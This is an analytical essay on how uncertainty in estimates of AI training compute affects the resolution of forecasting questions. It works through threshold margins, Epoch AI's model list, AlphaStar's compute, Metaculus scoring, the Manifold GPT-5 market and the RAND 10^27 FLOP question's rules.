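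If C's figure is an estimate accurate to within a factor of 10, it settles all three comparisons. So the workshop had picked an easy case, and a resolver could have used the estimate for C without waiting for an exact figure, as long as B's figure was sound.

### Estimates close to the threshold

When the margin is too small to settle the question, the resolver needs to know how likely errors of different sizes are, and the interval alone doesn't show that. A convenient assumption is that the error is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. An estimate is then as likely to be twice the true value as half of it, and small errors are more common than large ones.

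A bell curve has 5% of its area beyond 1.645 standard deviations on each side. If the 90% interval is a factor F either way, the standard deviation of the error, in orders of magnitude, is therefore

s = log10(F) / 1.645,

which is 0.29 for Confident, 0.61 for Likely and 0.91 for Speculative. For an estimate with margin m, the chance that the true value lies on the other side of the threshold is

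Φ(−log10(m) / s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Take a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, which the RAND Forecasting Initiative has used in a question, and an estimate of 5 × 10^26. The margin is 2. The chance that the system met the threshold after all is about 15% if the estimate is Confident, 31% if it is Likely and 37% if it is Speculative. The same formula gives the chance of a wrong answer for other margins:

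| Margin | Confident | Likely | Speculative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 27% | 39% | 42% |
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 37% |
| 3 | 5% | 22% | 30% |
| 5 | Under 1% | 13% | 22% |
| 10 | Under 1% | 5% | 14% |
| 31 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 5% |

A resolver who must answer immediately should still say no to the 10^27 question, because no is more likely under every grade. But with a Speculative estimate, that answer would be wrong more than a third of the time. Finding out which chips the developer used and for how long may raise a Speculative estimate to Confident. At a margin of 5, that would cut the chance of error from 22% to under 1%.

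I wouldn't rely much on the smallest percentages in the table. They allow for uncertain inputs but not for mistakes, such as the faulty convolution formula that inflated Epoch AI's worked example 6,400-fold or the workshop's unlabeled thousands. For a Confident estimate with a margin of 10, the calculated chance of error is about 0.03%, but the chance that somebody has misread a unit is surely higher.

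Questions about the compute record are also prone to error because the resolver picks the highest estimate among many systems. Suppose ten systems each used a tenth of the threshold, and each has an independent estimate good to 10x. Any one estimate has only a 5% chance of landing above the threshold, but there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten does, so a resolver who says yes whenever any estimate passes the threshold will often be wrong. Requiring an estimate to exceed the threshold tenfold reduces the 40% to about half a percent, because one of the estimates would have to be a hundred times too high.

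### Growth between two uncertain figures

In a question about growth, the old record's figure may be as rough as the new one's. On a logarithmic scale, growth is the difference between the two estimates. If their errors are independent and equally large, the error in the difference is √2, or about 1.41, times as large as either one. Two estimates that are each accurate to within a factor of 10 therefore require a margin of 10^1.41, or a factor of about 26. The margin is 4.7 for two Confident estimates and about 129 for two Speculative ones.

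The estimated growth must exceed the threshold by this margin. With two Likely estimates, a resolver needs estimated growth of about 52x to show that the record at least doubled, 208x to show that it grew at least 8x, and 830x to show that it grew at least 32x. OpenAI put the doubling time of its 2018 trend at 3.4 months (AI Impacts quoted 3.5), which implies growth of about 133x in two years. Even if compute had stayed exactly on that trend, two Likely estimates would have settled only the 2x threshold. Two Confident estimates would have settled 2x and 8x, but not 32x, which would have needed estimated growth of 151x.

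Experiment C also looks less clear-cut if B's figure is Speculative, like C's. C's margin of 495 is still enough to settle the 2x comparison, but its margin of 124 for 8x is just below the required 129, and the chance of error for 32x rises from 5% to 12%.

Some errors affect both estimates in the same way and cancel when the resolver divides one by the other. If a resolver assumes 33% utilization for two systems that both ran at 50%, both estimates are about a third too low, but their ratio is correct. The ratio is also correct if the resolver counts multiply-adds for both. If the errors have correlation ρ, the required margin is F^√(2(1 − ρ)). For two Likely estimates, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the margin from 26 to 10, and a correlation of 0.75 reduces it to about 5. It therefore makes sense to estimate both systems' compute by the same method, even when a slightly better method is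 available for one of them.

Benchmark scores are an exception, because training methods improve over time. Epoch AI chose not to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from its scores because the model came out later than the others Epoch had estimated that way, and better algorithms would have made its compute look larger than it was. Using the same curve to convert scores to compute for an early model and a late one would exaggerate the growth in compute between them.

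Showing that the record failed to grow is also harder than showing that it grew. One system with a large enough margin proves growth, but to prove a shortfall the resolver has to rule out every system announced in the interval, including those without a figure. If both estimates are rated Likely, a new system's estimate has to be at most one-thirteenth of the old record's before the chance that it doubled the record drops to 5%.

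### Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP

In 2025, Epoch AI sorted AI models into those above and below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute, without waiting for good figures. Its staff reviewed recent releases from developers with enough hardware, top scorers on benchmarks, and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They identified 33 publicly disclosed models that they estimated to be at or above the threshold.

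The list's own labels don't correspond exactly to the confidence grades. Nine of its 33 models are labeled High-precision, 14 Low-precision and ten Speculative. Eight of the Speculative models have no compute figure.

Of the 25 models with a figure, 13 are less than three times the threshold, so they would fail the margin rule even if every estimate deserved a Confident grade. If all the estimates were accurate only to within a factor of 10, just two models would pass, Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) and xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26). The Opus 4 figure is a guess based on the likely size of Anthropic's smaller models.

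Some estimates near the threshold rest on little evidence. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large, a French language model, used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, by dividing the known cost of training by a cloud company's rental price. If that estimate is accurate to within a factor of 10, there is a 47% chance that the model is actually below the threshold. Inflection-2.5's developer said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and would leave the model off the list. Epoch AI instead lists it at 1.0 × 10^25, the figure the developer reported for its weaker predecessor, Inflection-2, because Inflection-2.5 probably used at least as much compute.

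The benchmark method adds its own errors. Epoch AI tested it by hiding the known compute of several models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0, which is much better than would be expected from a Speculative grade. But five of the seven published estimates were too high, and two of those put the model on the wrong side of the threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, and Llama 3 70B used 6.3 × 10^24 but was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. Seven comparisons are too few to establish a bias, but these two errors are a reason to be wary of a benchmark-based "yes" when the estimate is only twice the threshold.

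A resolver can sometimes place a model above the threshold without a compute estimate for that model. Epoch AI couldn't use benchmark scores for o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, but o1 probably builds on a base model at least as capable as GPT-4o, whose training compute is estimated at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI counts the base model's compute, so further training can only increase o1's total. This argument is reasonable, but no stronger than the estimate for GPT-4o.

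The argument for the video models seems weaker. Epoch AI includes OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo models because they make better videos than Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because both companies have more computing power than Meta. But better output doesn't have to come from more compute. In its discussion of image generators, Epoch AI mentions Recraft V3, which was near the top of the leaderboards although its developer probably didn't have the resources for a run of that size.

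For some models, a grade overstates the doubt. GPT-4 is listed at 2.1 × 10^25, and a Speculative interval of 31x would leave a 36% chance that it is below the 10^25 threshold. The hardware reports allow a more direct check. If 25,000 A100s ran for 95 days, the total would be below the threshold only if utilization were under 16%, which is unlikely for a large company's main model. With 15,000 chips, utilization would have to be under 26%, which is possible, since that is only slightly below the usual range of 30 to 50%. The remaining doubt is therefore mostly about whether OpenAI used closer to 15,000 or 25,000 chips, and a resolver can look for evidence on that.

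Epoch AI also names 22 models that are probably below 10^25 FLOP but that it can't confidently rule out. Its list uses a best guess for each model, which is sensible for a dataset. A resolver who did the same could answer nearly every question, but would get many of the close ones wrong. With the margin rule, the resolver would give fewer wrong answers but leave many more questions open.

The choice of standard matters less if the question is whether any model has passed 10^25. If three models each have an independent 70% chance of being above the threshold, there is a 97% chance that at least one is. If all three estimates come from the same benchmark curve, the combined chance may be little higher than 70%, because an error in the curve affects them all. That shared error hardly matters in this case, since Grok-3's training compute is 46 times the threshold.

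### AlphaStar and Avogadro's number

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, is a harder case because outsiders disagreed about what the published details meant. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), announced on 24 January, describes a "league" of agents that trained by playing one another. The league ran for 14 days, with 16 of Google's TPUs for each agent, and a chart shows agents numbered up to 600.

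A forum commenter worked out from this the 28,000 petaflop/s-days that workshop participants later quoted. At a peak speed of 420 × 10^12 operations a second for each TPU, 600 agents could perform

600 × 16 × 420 × 10^12 = 4.0 × 10^18 operations a second.

The commenter took half of this as the average, which assumes the league grew steadily to 600 agents. Multiplying by 14 days gave about 28,000 petaflop/s-days, or 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

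That calculation assumes the hardware ran at full speed throughout. OpenAI usually assumed 33% utilization when it estimated compute from GPU time, and at that rate AlphaStar's total falls to about 9,300 petaflop/s-days.

The commenter also assumed that every agent kept training after joining the league. But DeepMind wrote that it froze the original competitors as new ones branched off from them. A frozen agent can still serve as an opponent, but it no longer learns, so the number of agents training at any one time may have been far below 600.

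*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the paper by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues on a later version, supports this reading. It reports that the league trained 12 agents, each on 32 TPUs over 44 days. These agents regularly added copies of themselves to the league, which produced almost 900 distinct players. If the 600 agents in January were also mostly saved copies, and 12 were training at a time, the January total would be only about 370 petaflop/s-days at 33% utilization. But January's league may have worked differently, and the number training at once remains a guess.

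It is also unclear what DeepMind meant by a "TPU". The speed of 420 × 10^12 operations a second is for a board with four chips. If DeepMind was counting single chips, every estimate falls by a factor of about four.

It is also unclear which agents belong to "one particular system", in the workshop's phrase. In the later version, DeepMind tested three main agents, one for each playable race, and the other nine existed to find weaknesses in them or in the league. An argument for counting one agent is that each main agent plays on its own. OpenAI also left ensembles, which combine several models, out of its trend, according to a footnote in *AI and compute* (2018).

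I think the argument for counting the whole league is stronger. The agents learned by playing one another, so the opponents' training helped produce the final player. Vinyals and colleagues tested this in a smaller experiment. The main agents' Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from 1,540 in a league of main agents alone to 1,824 after the researchers added the two kinds of opponent that look for weaknesses. In the January version, the final AlphaStar was a mixture of agents from the league.

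The table compares each reading with Avogadro's number, 6.02 × 10^23, and with AlphaGo Zero's 1,800 petaflop/s-days. A TPU means a four-chip board except where the table mentions single chips.

| AlphaStar estimate | Petaflop/s-days | FLOP | Relative to Avogadro's number | Relative to AlphaGo Zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January, 300 agents on average, full speed | 28,000 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 4x | 16x |
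| January, 300 agents on average, 33% utilization | 9,300 | 8.0 × 10^23 | 1.3x | 5.2x |
| January, one agent, 33% utilization | 31 | 2.7 × 10^21 | 0.004x | 0.02x |
| October, 12 agents, full speed | 7,100 | 6.1 × 10^23 | 1.02x | 3.9x |
| October, 12 agents, 33% utilization | 2,300 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 0.34x | 1.3x |
| October, 12 agents, 33% utilization, single chips | 585 | 5.1 × 10^22 | 0.08x | 0.3x |
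| October, one agent, 33% utilization | 195 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 0.03x | 0.1x |

The January figures alone span a factor of 900, almost as wide as a full Speculative interval. Much of that range comes from unclear definitions rather than measurement error. A rule about what counts as one system would remove a large part of it, and DeepMind could say in one line whether "TPU" means a chip or a board.

A week before DeepMind's January announcement, Metaculus opened its question about an Avogadro's number of operations by the end of 2019. It stopped taking forecasts on 15 March, so the 68 forecasters could have seen an estimate four times the threshold, but not the October details that make that estimate look too high. An earlier version of the question, with a deadline at the end of 2018, drew 141 forecasters and a community forecast of 40%. Metaculus resolved both questions no.

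AlphaStar could have mattered to both questions. It beat a professional player in test matches on 19 December 2018, so its training had finished by then, but DeepMind didn't announce it until January 2019. If the forum estimate had been right, the 2018 question would have resolved yes under a rule based on the training date, and the 2019 question would have resolved yes under a rule based on the announcement date. The actual resolutions are consistent with a low figure for AlphaStar but don't confirm one. It is unclear why Metaculus resolved either question as it did, or whether it considered AlphaStar.

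For the October version, the published details support a "no" even on the most generous reading. If the whole league counts and every TPU is a four-chip board, the total reaches Avogadro's number of operations only at 98% utilization. Epoch AI's single-chip experiments reached 75% at most, and utilization in large training runs is usually much lower. The hardware couldn't realistically have done that many operations in 44 days, so a resolver doesn't need a probability distribution.

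It is less clear whether the January version reached the threshold. At 33% utilization, it would have done so if its league had trained an average of about 225 agents at once. The forum estimate is based on 300, while the October paper suggests a number closer to 12. I think the lower number is much more plausible, but a resolver who wanted to be sure would have to ask DeepMind.

Epoch AI also seems to have settled on a low figure. Its *Tracking large scale AI models* describes a dataset of models above 10^23 FLOP and reports no game-playing models in it after AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, from 2017. If Epoch AI considered AlphaStar, it must have estimated the training compute at no more than 10^23 FLOP, about a sixth of Avogadro's number. That fits the October estimate based on single chips.

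### Whether the record doubled after AlphaGo Zero

AlphaStar also affects the growth questions. To double AlphaGo Zero's record, it would have needed 3,600 petaflop/s-days. The forum estimate passes the 2x and 8x thresholds but not 32x. At 33% utilization, the same league passes only 2x. The October version at 33% gives growth of at most 1.3x, which passes none of the thresholds.

The October figure settles the Avogadro question but not this one. If "TPUs" means boards, the league would have used twice AlphaGo Zero's compute at 51% utilization, which is high but possible, since LaMDA trained at 56.5%. AlphaGo Zero's figure is also uncertain, because OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of two or three. If both figures count as Confident and their errors are independent, the chance that the October version used at least twice AlphaGo Zero's compute is about 32%.

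The answer also depends on when each system was announced. DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017 and the later version of AlphaStar on 30 October 2019, in a post titled *AlphaStar* (2019). A two-year interval that begins with AlphaGo Zero therefore ends 12 days before the later version appears, and only the January version of AlphaStar can double the record within it.

All three growth questions should have resolved yes on Epoch AI's figures, though it is unclear how Metaculus resolved them. According to Epoch AI, the next model trained at a scale similar to AlphaGo Zero's was Google's Meena, in 2020, so more than two years passed without a doubling.

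The high estimates for AlphaStar lead to the same answer for a different reason. If AlphaStar used 9,300 or 28,000 petaflop/s-days, it set a new record in January 2019, and the interval after AlphaGo Zero contained a doubling. But GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used at most about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. The record would then not have grown from January 2019 to January 2021, and one such interval is enough for all three questions to resolve yes. Only an announced system that had no published figure and used far more compute than GPT-3 could have changed that. The workshop participants who gave the 2x question 14% or 20% were probably too sure that the record would keep doubling.

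## Questions that ask for a number or a range

On a yes-or-no question, a resolver's estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten and still give the right answer, as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold. When the question asks for the amount of compute, the resolver has to enter one value, and each forecaster's score depends on how much probability they placed on that value, so any error changes the scores. If the question offers a set of ranges instead, an error matters only if it moves the value into another range, but there are several boundaries it could cross rather than one threshold.

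### Three values from Metaculus

Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) asks for the compute record on each of several dates. It took forecasts from January 2021 to March 2025, and the last resolution is due at the end of 2030. Metaculus has recorded values of 13.5k, 31.7k and 321k petaflop/s-days, where k stands for a thousand. It is unclear which systems it had in mind, but Epoch AI's figures for the largest runs of the period suggest a candidate for each:

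| Recorded value | In FLOP | Closest system and announcement date | Epoch AI's figure | Recorded value is higher by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13.5k | 1.17 × 10^24 | Megatron-Turing NLG, 11 October 2021 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 36% |
| 31.7k | 2.74 × 10^24 | PaLM, 4 April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 10% |
| 321k | 2.77 × 10^25 | GPT-4, 15 March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 32% |

The first match is the most convincing because a hardware calculation reproduces the recorded value. The calculation is for Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from Microsoft and NVIDIA. If 2,240 A100 chips each performed 126 × 10^12 operations a second, and each of the 68,919 batches of text took 60.1 seconds, the total is 1.17 × 10^24 FLOP, or 13.5k petaflop/s-days.

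Counting operations gives a figure lower than 13.5k petaflop/s-days. According to NVIDIA's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, the model has 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that makes 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 9.9k petaflop/s-days, which is also Epoch AI's figure. The gap may exist because the chips repeated the forward pass to save memory instead of storing its results. Repeating it raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight, a third more. If so, the right figure is 13.5k for the operations the chips performed and 9.9k for those the model required.

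Epoch AI puts the training compute of PaLM, a Google language model, at about 29k petaflop/s-days. A model that Google built by training PaLM further would fit 31.7k petaflop/s-days better, since its total would include PaLM's compute.

It is harder to tell which model the value of 321k refers to. The Metaculus user Tamay (2022) had asked for GPT-4's compute in a separate question, *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4*, which Metaculus resolved on 23 October 2023 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 243k petaflop/s-days. If 321k also refers to GPT-4, Metaculus has recorded two figures for the same model that differ by a third. The other candidate is Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced that December, but Epoch AI's estimate for it is 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, or 579k, which is 1.8 times 321k.

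The extra digits in 321k and 13.5k come from converting units and don't show how good the estimates are, though they suggest accuracy to a fraction of a percent. The GPT-4 estimate of 321k petaflop/s-days is only Speculative, so its 90% interval runs from about 10k to 10 million. The low end is below the 13.5k recorded for Megatron-Turing NLG at an earlier date. That model's developers disclosed enough for a Confident grade, so its interval is 4.5k to 40.5k. The extra digits don't distort the scores much, since rounding 321k to 300k would change it by only 7%.

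### What a threefold error does to the scores

Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which in its simplest form is the natural logarithm of the probability density that a forecaster placed at the recorded value. For a forecast shaped like a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with median m and a standard deviation of σ orders of magnitude, the score at a recorded value x is

score = −ln(σ√(2π)) − (log10(x/m))² / (2σ²).

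The first term rewards a narrow forecast. The second is the penalty for a miss, and it grows faster when the forecast is narrow.

For the date that resolved at 13.5k, Metaculus shows a community median of 17.0k, with a quarter of the probability below 7.7k and a quarter above 37.3k. These quartiles are almost equally far from the median on a logarithmic scale, so a bell curve with σ = 0.51 fits well. (By October 2024, Metaculus was displaying the same forecast and the same positive scores beside 321k. They fit 13.5k much better, because 321k is nearly nine times the upper quartile.)

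Suppose the true value was 40.5k, which is three times what Metaculus recorded and just inside a Confident interval. Suppose also that two more forecasters both had a median of 40.5k. The first gave a 90% interval of 3x either way, and the second gave 10x either way.

| Forecast | Score at the true value, 40.5k | Score at the recorded value, 13.5k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median 40.5k, 90% interval of 3x | 0.32 | −1.03 |
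| Median 40.5k, 90% interval of 10x | −0.42 | −0.73 |
| Community, median 17.0k | −0.52 | −0.26 |

The error reverses the ranking, so the forecaster with the right median and the narrowest interval comes last instead of first, while the community gains. The same error would not have affected the result of a yes-or-no question with a threshold of 4k, slightly above GPT-3's compute.

Smaller errors distort scores much less. If Metaculus had recorded the 9.9k from operation counting instead of 13.5k, the community's score would have fallen by less than 0.1.

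Forecasters can protect themselves by predicting the figure the resolver will record instead of the compute the developer used. Someone who knows the true compute to within 3x, but expects the resolver's estimate to be accurate only to within 10x, should combine the two errors and give a 90% interval of about 13x. Their knowledge of the system then improves their score very little.

Forecasters on the GPT-4 question may have been predicting the published estimate rather than the true value. The middle half of the community's forecast ran from 4.9 × 10^24 to 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 5.9. Epoch AI grades its GPT-4 estimate Speculative, which implies a middle half spanning a factor of about 17. The community's range was therefore too narrow for the true value but reasonable for the published estimate, which is easier to guess.

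A later Metaculus series, *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used in large* (2022), asks about the highest "estimated" computation in large training runs, so the correct answer is an estimate by definition. A resolver can enter it without claiming to know the true value, and forecasters know that they also have to predict estimation errors. The drawback is that the question is now partly about the estimators, so even a forecaster who knew a run's exact compute would have to guess how far off the published figure would be.

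### The GPT-5 market

Manifold is a site where people trade on forecasting questions, mostly with play money. In its market *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?*, traders choose among six ranges, and the middle four each span a factor of about three. The market resolves on OpenAI's figure or, if there is none, on the first credible estimate in a database named in the rules. An estimate exactly on a boundary goes to the higher range.

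That last rule may decide how the market resolves, because Epoch AI's best guess for GPT-5 is reportedly about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the boundary between the two lowest ranges. The guess fits Epoch AI's view that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI puts at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Under the boundary rule, an estimate of 5 × 10^25 resolves the market to the range from 5 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26. If the error is lognormal, the probability that the true value lies in that range is 45% for a Confident estimate, 28% for a Likely one and 20% for a Speculative one. The probability that it lies below the range is 50% in all three cases, so the rule selects a range that is less likely to be correct than the one below it.

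The estimate could be off by a factor of ten, but if it were just 2% lower, at 4.9 × 10^25, bets on the lowest range would pay in full instead of bets on the next one. In June 2025, two months before OpenAI released GPT-5, traders priced the lowest range at 1.1% and the next one at 10%. It is unclear how Manifold resolved the market.

Even a rough figure shows that most traders expected far too much compute. The three highest ranges, which begin at 4.5 × 10^26, had a combined price of 60%. Given Epoch AI's best guess of 5 × 10^25, the chance that GPT-5 belongs in any of them is about 6% if the estimate is graded Likely and 15% if it is graded Speculative. One trader had started from Epoch AI's figure of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3, assumed that frontier compute doubles every five months, and arrived at about 10^27 for GPT-5, 20 times Epoch AI's best guess. Extrapolating from OpenAI's earlier models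 would have given an even higher figure, near 2 × 10^27, because each whole-numbered GPT generation had used about 100 times the compute of the one before, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5 broke both patterns because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

A market with the same ranges would have been hard to resolve for Grok-3, because Epoch AI has two figures for the model that fall on opposite sides of the boundary at 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its list of large models gives 4.6 × 10^26 and labels the estimate high-precision, while its data on training clusters gives 3.5 × 10^26. The two figures differ by less than a third.

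### Recording the largest of several estimates

The GPT-5 market is about one named model, but forecasters in the Metaculus series predict a maximum. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to make the recorded maximum too large, just as it can produce a false "yes" on a threshold question.

Suppose five developers each complete a training run of the same size, and each run has an independent estimate at the Likely grade, with a standard deviation of 0.61 orders of magnitude. The largest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the recorded maximum will be too high by an average of 1.16 × 0.61 = 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 5. It will be too low only if all five estimates are too low, which has a 3% chance. The average excess is a factor of 2.2 with Confident estimates and 11 with Speculative ones.

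The bias shrinks when one training run is much larger than the others, but the top estimates are sometimes close together. By late July 2024, the four highest on Epoch AI's list were Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 each, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10^25. All four are within a factor of 1.4, and only Llama's figure has the high-precision label. Gemini Ultra may well have been the largest, but a rough estimate is also more likely than a precise one to land far above the rest by chance.

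Shared errors reduce the bias. If the five errors have a correlation of 0.5, for example because the estimates come partly from the same benchmark curve, the average excess falls from 5x to about 3x. The shared error can still make all five estimates too high or all five too low.

Overestimating the record also affects later dates, because a maximum "ever used" can't fall unless somebody revises the old estimate. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about 5x a year. At that rate, a record five times too high would hide a year of real growth, and forecasters who correctly predicted that growth would lose points for it.

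Simulation can make the bias worse. Suppose the resolver draws a possible true value from each system's interval, takes the largest, repeats this many times and averages the results on a logarithmic scale. With five training runs that used equal compute, this adds a second set of random errors to the first and raises the average excess from 5x to 10x. Before simulating, the resolver has to move the estimates closer together to allow for the chance that the highest is an overestimate. If the resolver knew that the runs were equal, averaging the logarithms of the five estimates would remove the bias. In practice nobody knows how much the runs differ, so the resolver has to use other information, such as how many chips each developer had, to judge how far to move the estimates.

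### Wider ranges and split payouts

The simplest way to reduce the damage from rough estimates is to make the ranges wider. If an estimate is in the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true value is in the same range is:

| Width of the range | Confident | Likely | Speculative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3x | 59% | 31% | 21% |
| 10x | 92% | 59% | 42% |
| 100x | Over 99% | 90% | 73% |

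The GPT-5 market's threefold ranges are therefore too narrow for anything worse than a Confident estimate. Hundredfold ranges would be safe for a Likely one, but few people would want to forecast with them, because almost everyone would choose the same range. Tenfold ranges seem a fair compromise. Fewer estimates would also fall near a boundary, but when an estimate is at the very bottom of a range, the true figure still has a 50% chance of being below it, however wide the range is.

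Ranges should also be equally wide on a logarithmic scale. A range from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP spans a factor of two, but a range of the same arithmetic width starting at 10^27 spans a factor of only 1.1. With ranges of equal arithmetic width, the same proportional error is therefore much more likely to put a high estimate in the wrong range than a low one.

Tamay Besiroglu, who created the GPT-5 market, originally gave it uneven ranges. When a trader named Bolton Bailey announced that he was betting on the basis of the uneven scale, Besiroglu changed the ranges to steps of about a factor of three. Bailey agreed that the new ranges were much more even but sold his positions, because the options no longer covered the ranges he had bet on. Apparently nobody else had traded in the meantime. At one point two ranges also overlapped, so any value between 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^26 would have belonged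 to both. A creator can avoid both problems by settling the ranges before trading opens.

A more thorough remedy is to split the payout among the ranges according to the chance that each is correct. For an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the shares would be:

| Range in FLOP | Price, June 2025 | Confident | Likely | Speculative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 5 × 10^25 | 1.1% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
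| 5 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 | 10% | 45% | 28% | 20% |
| 1.5 × 10^26 to 4.5 × 10^26 | 28% | 5% | 16% | 15% |
| 4.5 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^27 | 31% | Under 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 1.4 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^27 | 22% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 4% |
| Over 4 × 10^27 | 7% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 2% |

A small change in the estimate near a boundary now has little effect on the payout. If the estimate moves from 5.0 to 4.9 × 10^25 at the Likely grade, the lowest range's share rises from 50% to 51%. Under the existing rule, the same change would transfer the whole payout.

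However, the shares are only as accurate as the error distribution used to calculate them. If the resolver applied a Speculative grade mechanically, 30% of the payout would go to ranges above 1.5 × 10^26. Other evidence makes those ranges improbable, because GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, whose estimate is less than half that figure. If the resolver instead adjusted the shares by hand, traders would have more to dispute than they would with a single winning range.

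A question that asks for a number can work the same way. The resolver enters a probability distribution, and each forecaster receives the average of their scores for all the possible values, weighted by probability. If the resolver's distributions are accurate, and forecasters know nothing that the resolver doesn't, their average score over many questions will be about what they would have scored against the true values.

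That second condition is a serious limitation. In the earlier example, where the true value was 40.5k, suppose Metaculus had entered a Confident distribution centred on 13.5k instead of the single number. The best-informed forecaster's score would have dropped further, from −1.03 to −1.53, while the community's would have dropped from −0.26 to −0.42. An employee of the developer who knew the compute almost exactly would still have scored worse than the community.

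## Deciding in advance whose figure counts

Metaculus may have recorded two figures for GPT-4, and Epoch AI has published two for Grok-3. Forecasters need to know which figure the resolver will use, or they can be right about the model and still lose points. The question writer can settle this before forecasting opens by naming the sources, ranking them and explaining what happens if none has a figure.

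### The RAND question on a 10^27 FLOP model

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a forecasting question with detailed rules. RAND, an American research organisation, opened it on 17 September 2025. Forecasters give one probability that a US entity will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027, and another that a non-US entity will. Both can happen, so the two probabilities needn't add up to 100%. In December 2025 the crowd's consensus was 81% for a US entity and 55% for a non-US one, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*.

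| Situation | What RAND's administrators do |
| --- | --- |
| The developer states the training compute | Use that figure, even if Epoch AI's differs |
| The developer gives no figure | Wait for Epoch AI's estimate |
| The developer gives no figure and Epoch AI no longer publishes estimates | Consult experts, other research organisations' estimates, or both |
| Epoch AI grades its estimate Speculative or Unknown | Use it anyway |
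| A model published by 31 May 2027 qualifies | Resolve yes as of its publication date |
| A model published before the question opened turns out to qualify | Void the question |

Putting the developer first makes sense, because only the developer has the records of the run. But the developer and Epoch AI may not count the same operations, and RAND doesn't define which ones belong to training. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and generating its synthetic training data took another 25%, the share Epoch AI reports for phi-4. Epoch AI would leave out the compute used to generate the data and record 9 × 10^26, so the question would resolve no. If the developer included that compute, as the European Union's AI Act does, it could announce 1.1 × 10^27, and the question would resolve yes.

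The essay *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) points out that units can cause the same trouble. A developer who counts a multiply-add as one operation could report 5 × 10^26 for a run that Epoch AI would put at 10^27. Under RAND's ranking, the question would resolve using the lower number.

RAND's fallback also has a gap, because it turns to experts only if the developer is silent and Epoch AI has stopped publishing estimates. Epoch AI might keep publishing but never produce a figure for the model in question, as with eight of the models on its list of those above 10^25 FLOP. The administrators would then keep waiting, with no date on which the experts take over. It is also unclear whether an entry that places a model above 10^27 FLOP without giving a number would count as an estimate.

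RAND goes by a model's publication date, although the question's title asks about training. A model that finishes training in April 2027 but is published in July doesn't count. If a model does qualify, RAND doesn't score forecasts made after the model was published, even if Epoch AI's estimate arrives months later.

The voiding rule protects forecasters if the answer was already yes when they began forecasting. At launch, RAND cited Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known model. If Likely is the right grade for that estimate, there is a 31% chance that Grok 4 had already reached 10^27, though RAND would void the question only if someone produced the evidence. xAI is American, but the rule voids "this question", so a correction to Grok 4's figure might also void the forecasts about non-US entities. RAND could have avoided this by counting only models published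 after the question opened.

Sorting models by country can also leave some out. RAND tells forecasters to filter Epoch AI's table by country, using "is exactly" United States to find US models and "none of" United States to find non-US models. A model that American and British organisations built together would match neither filter.

By July 2026, the question had come to depend heavily on what Epoch AI published. Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, a year after its release. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate of 5x a year, the record should double in just over five months. Either growth had slowed sharply or larger runs had taken place for which Epoch AI had no figure. Even a forecaster who was certain that larger runs had taken place would have had to guess whether Epoch AI would ever publish a figure for one.

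### Polls, panels and councils

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses AI Safety Levels (ASL) to decide what safeguards a model needs. The Manifold market *How many FLOPs will go into training the first ASL-3 model?* is about the training compute of the first model at the third level. Its creator resolves it after the "first credible report" of a figure. If traders reasonably disagree about what is credible, the creator holds a one-week poll. If they disagree about how to estimate compute, the creator follows the method in Epoch AI's most recent report at the time of resolution, as closely as is practical.

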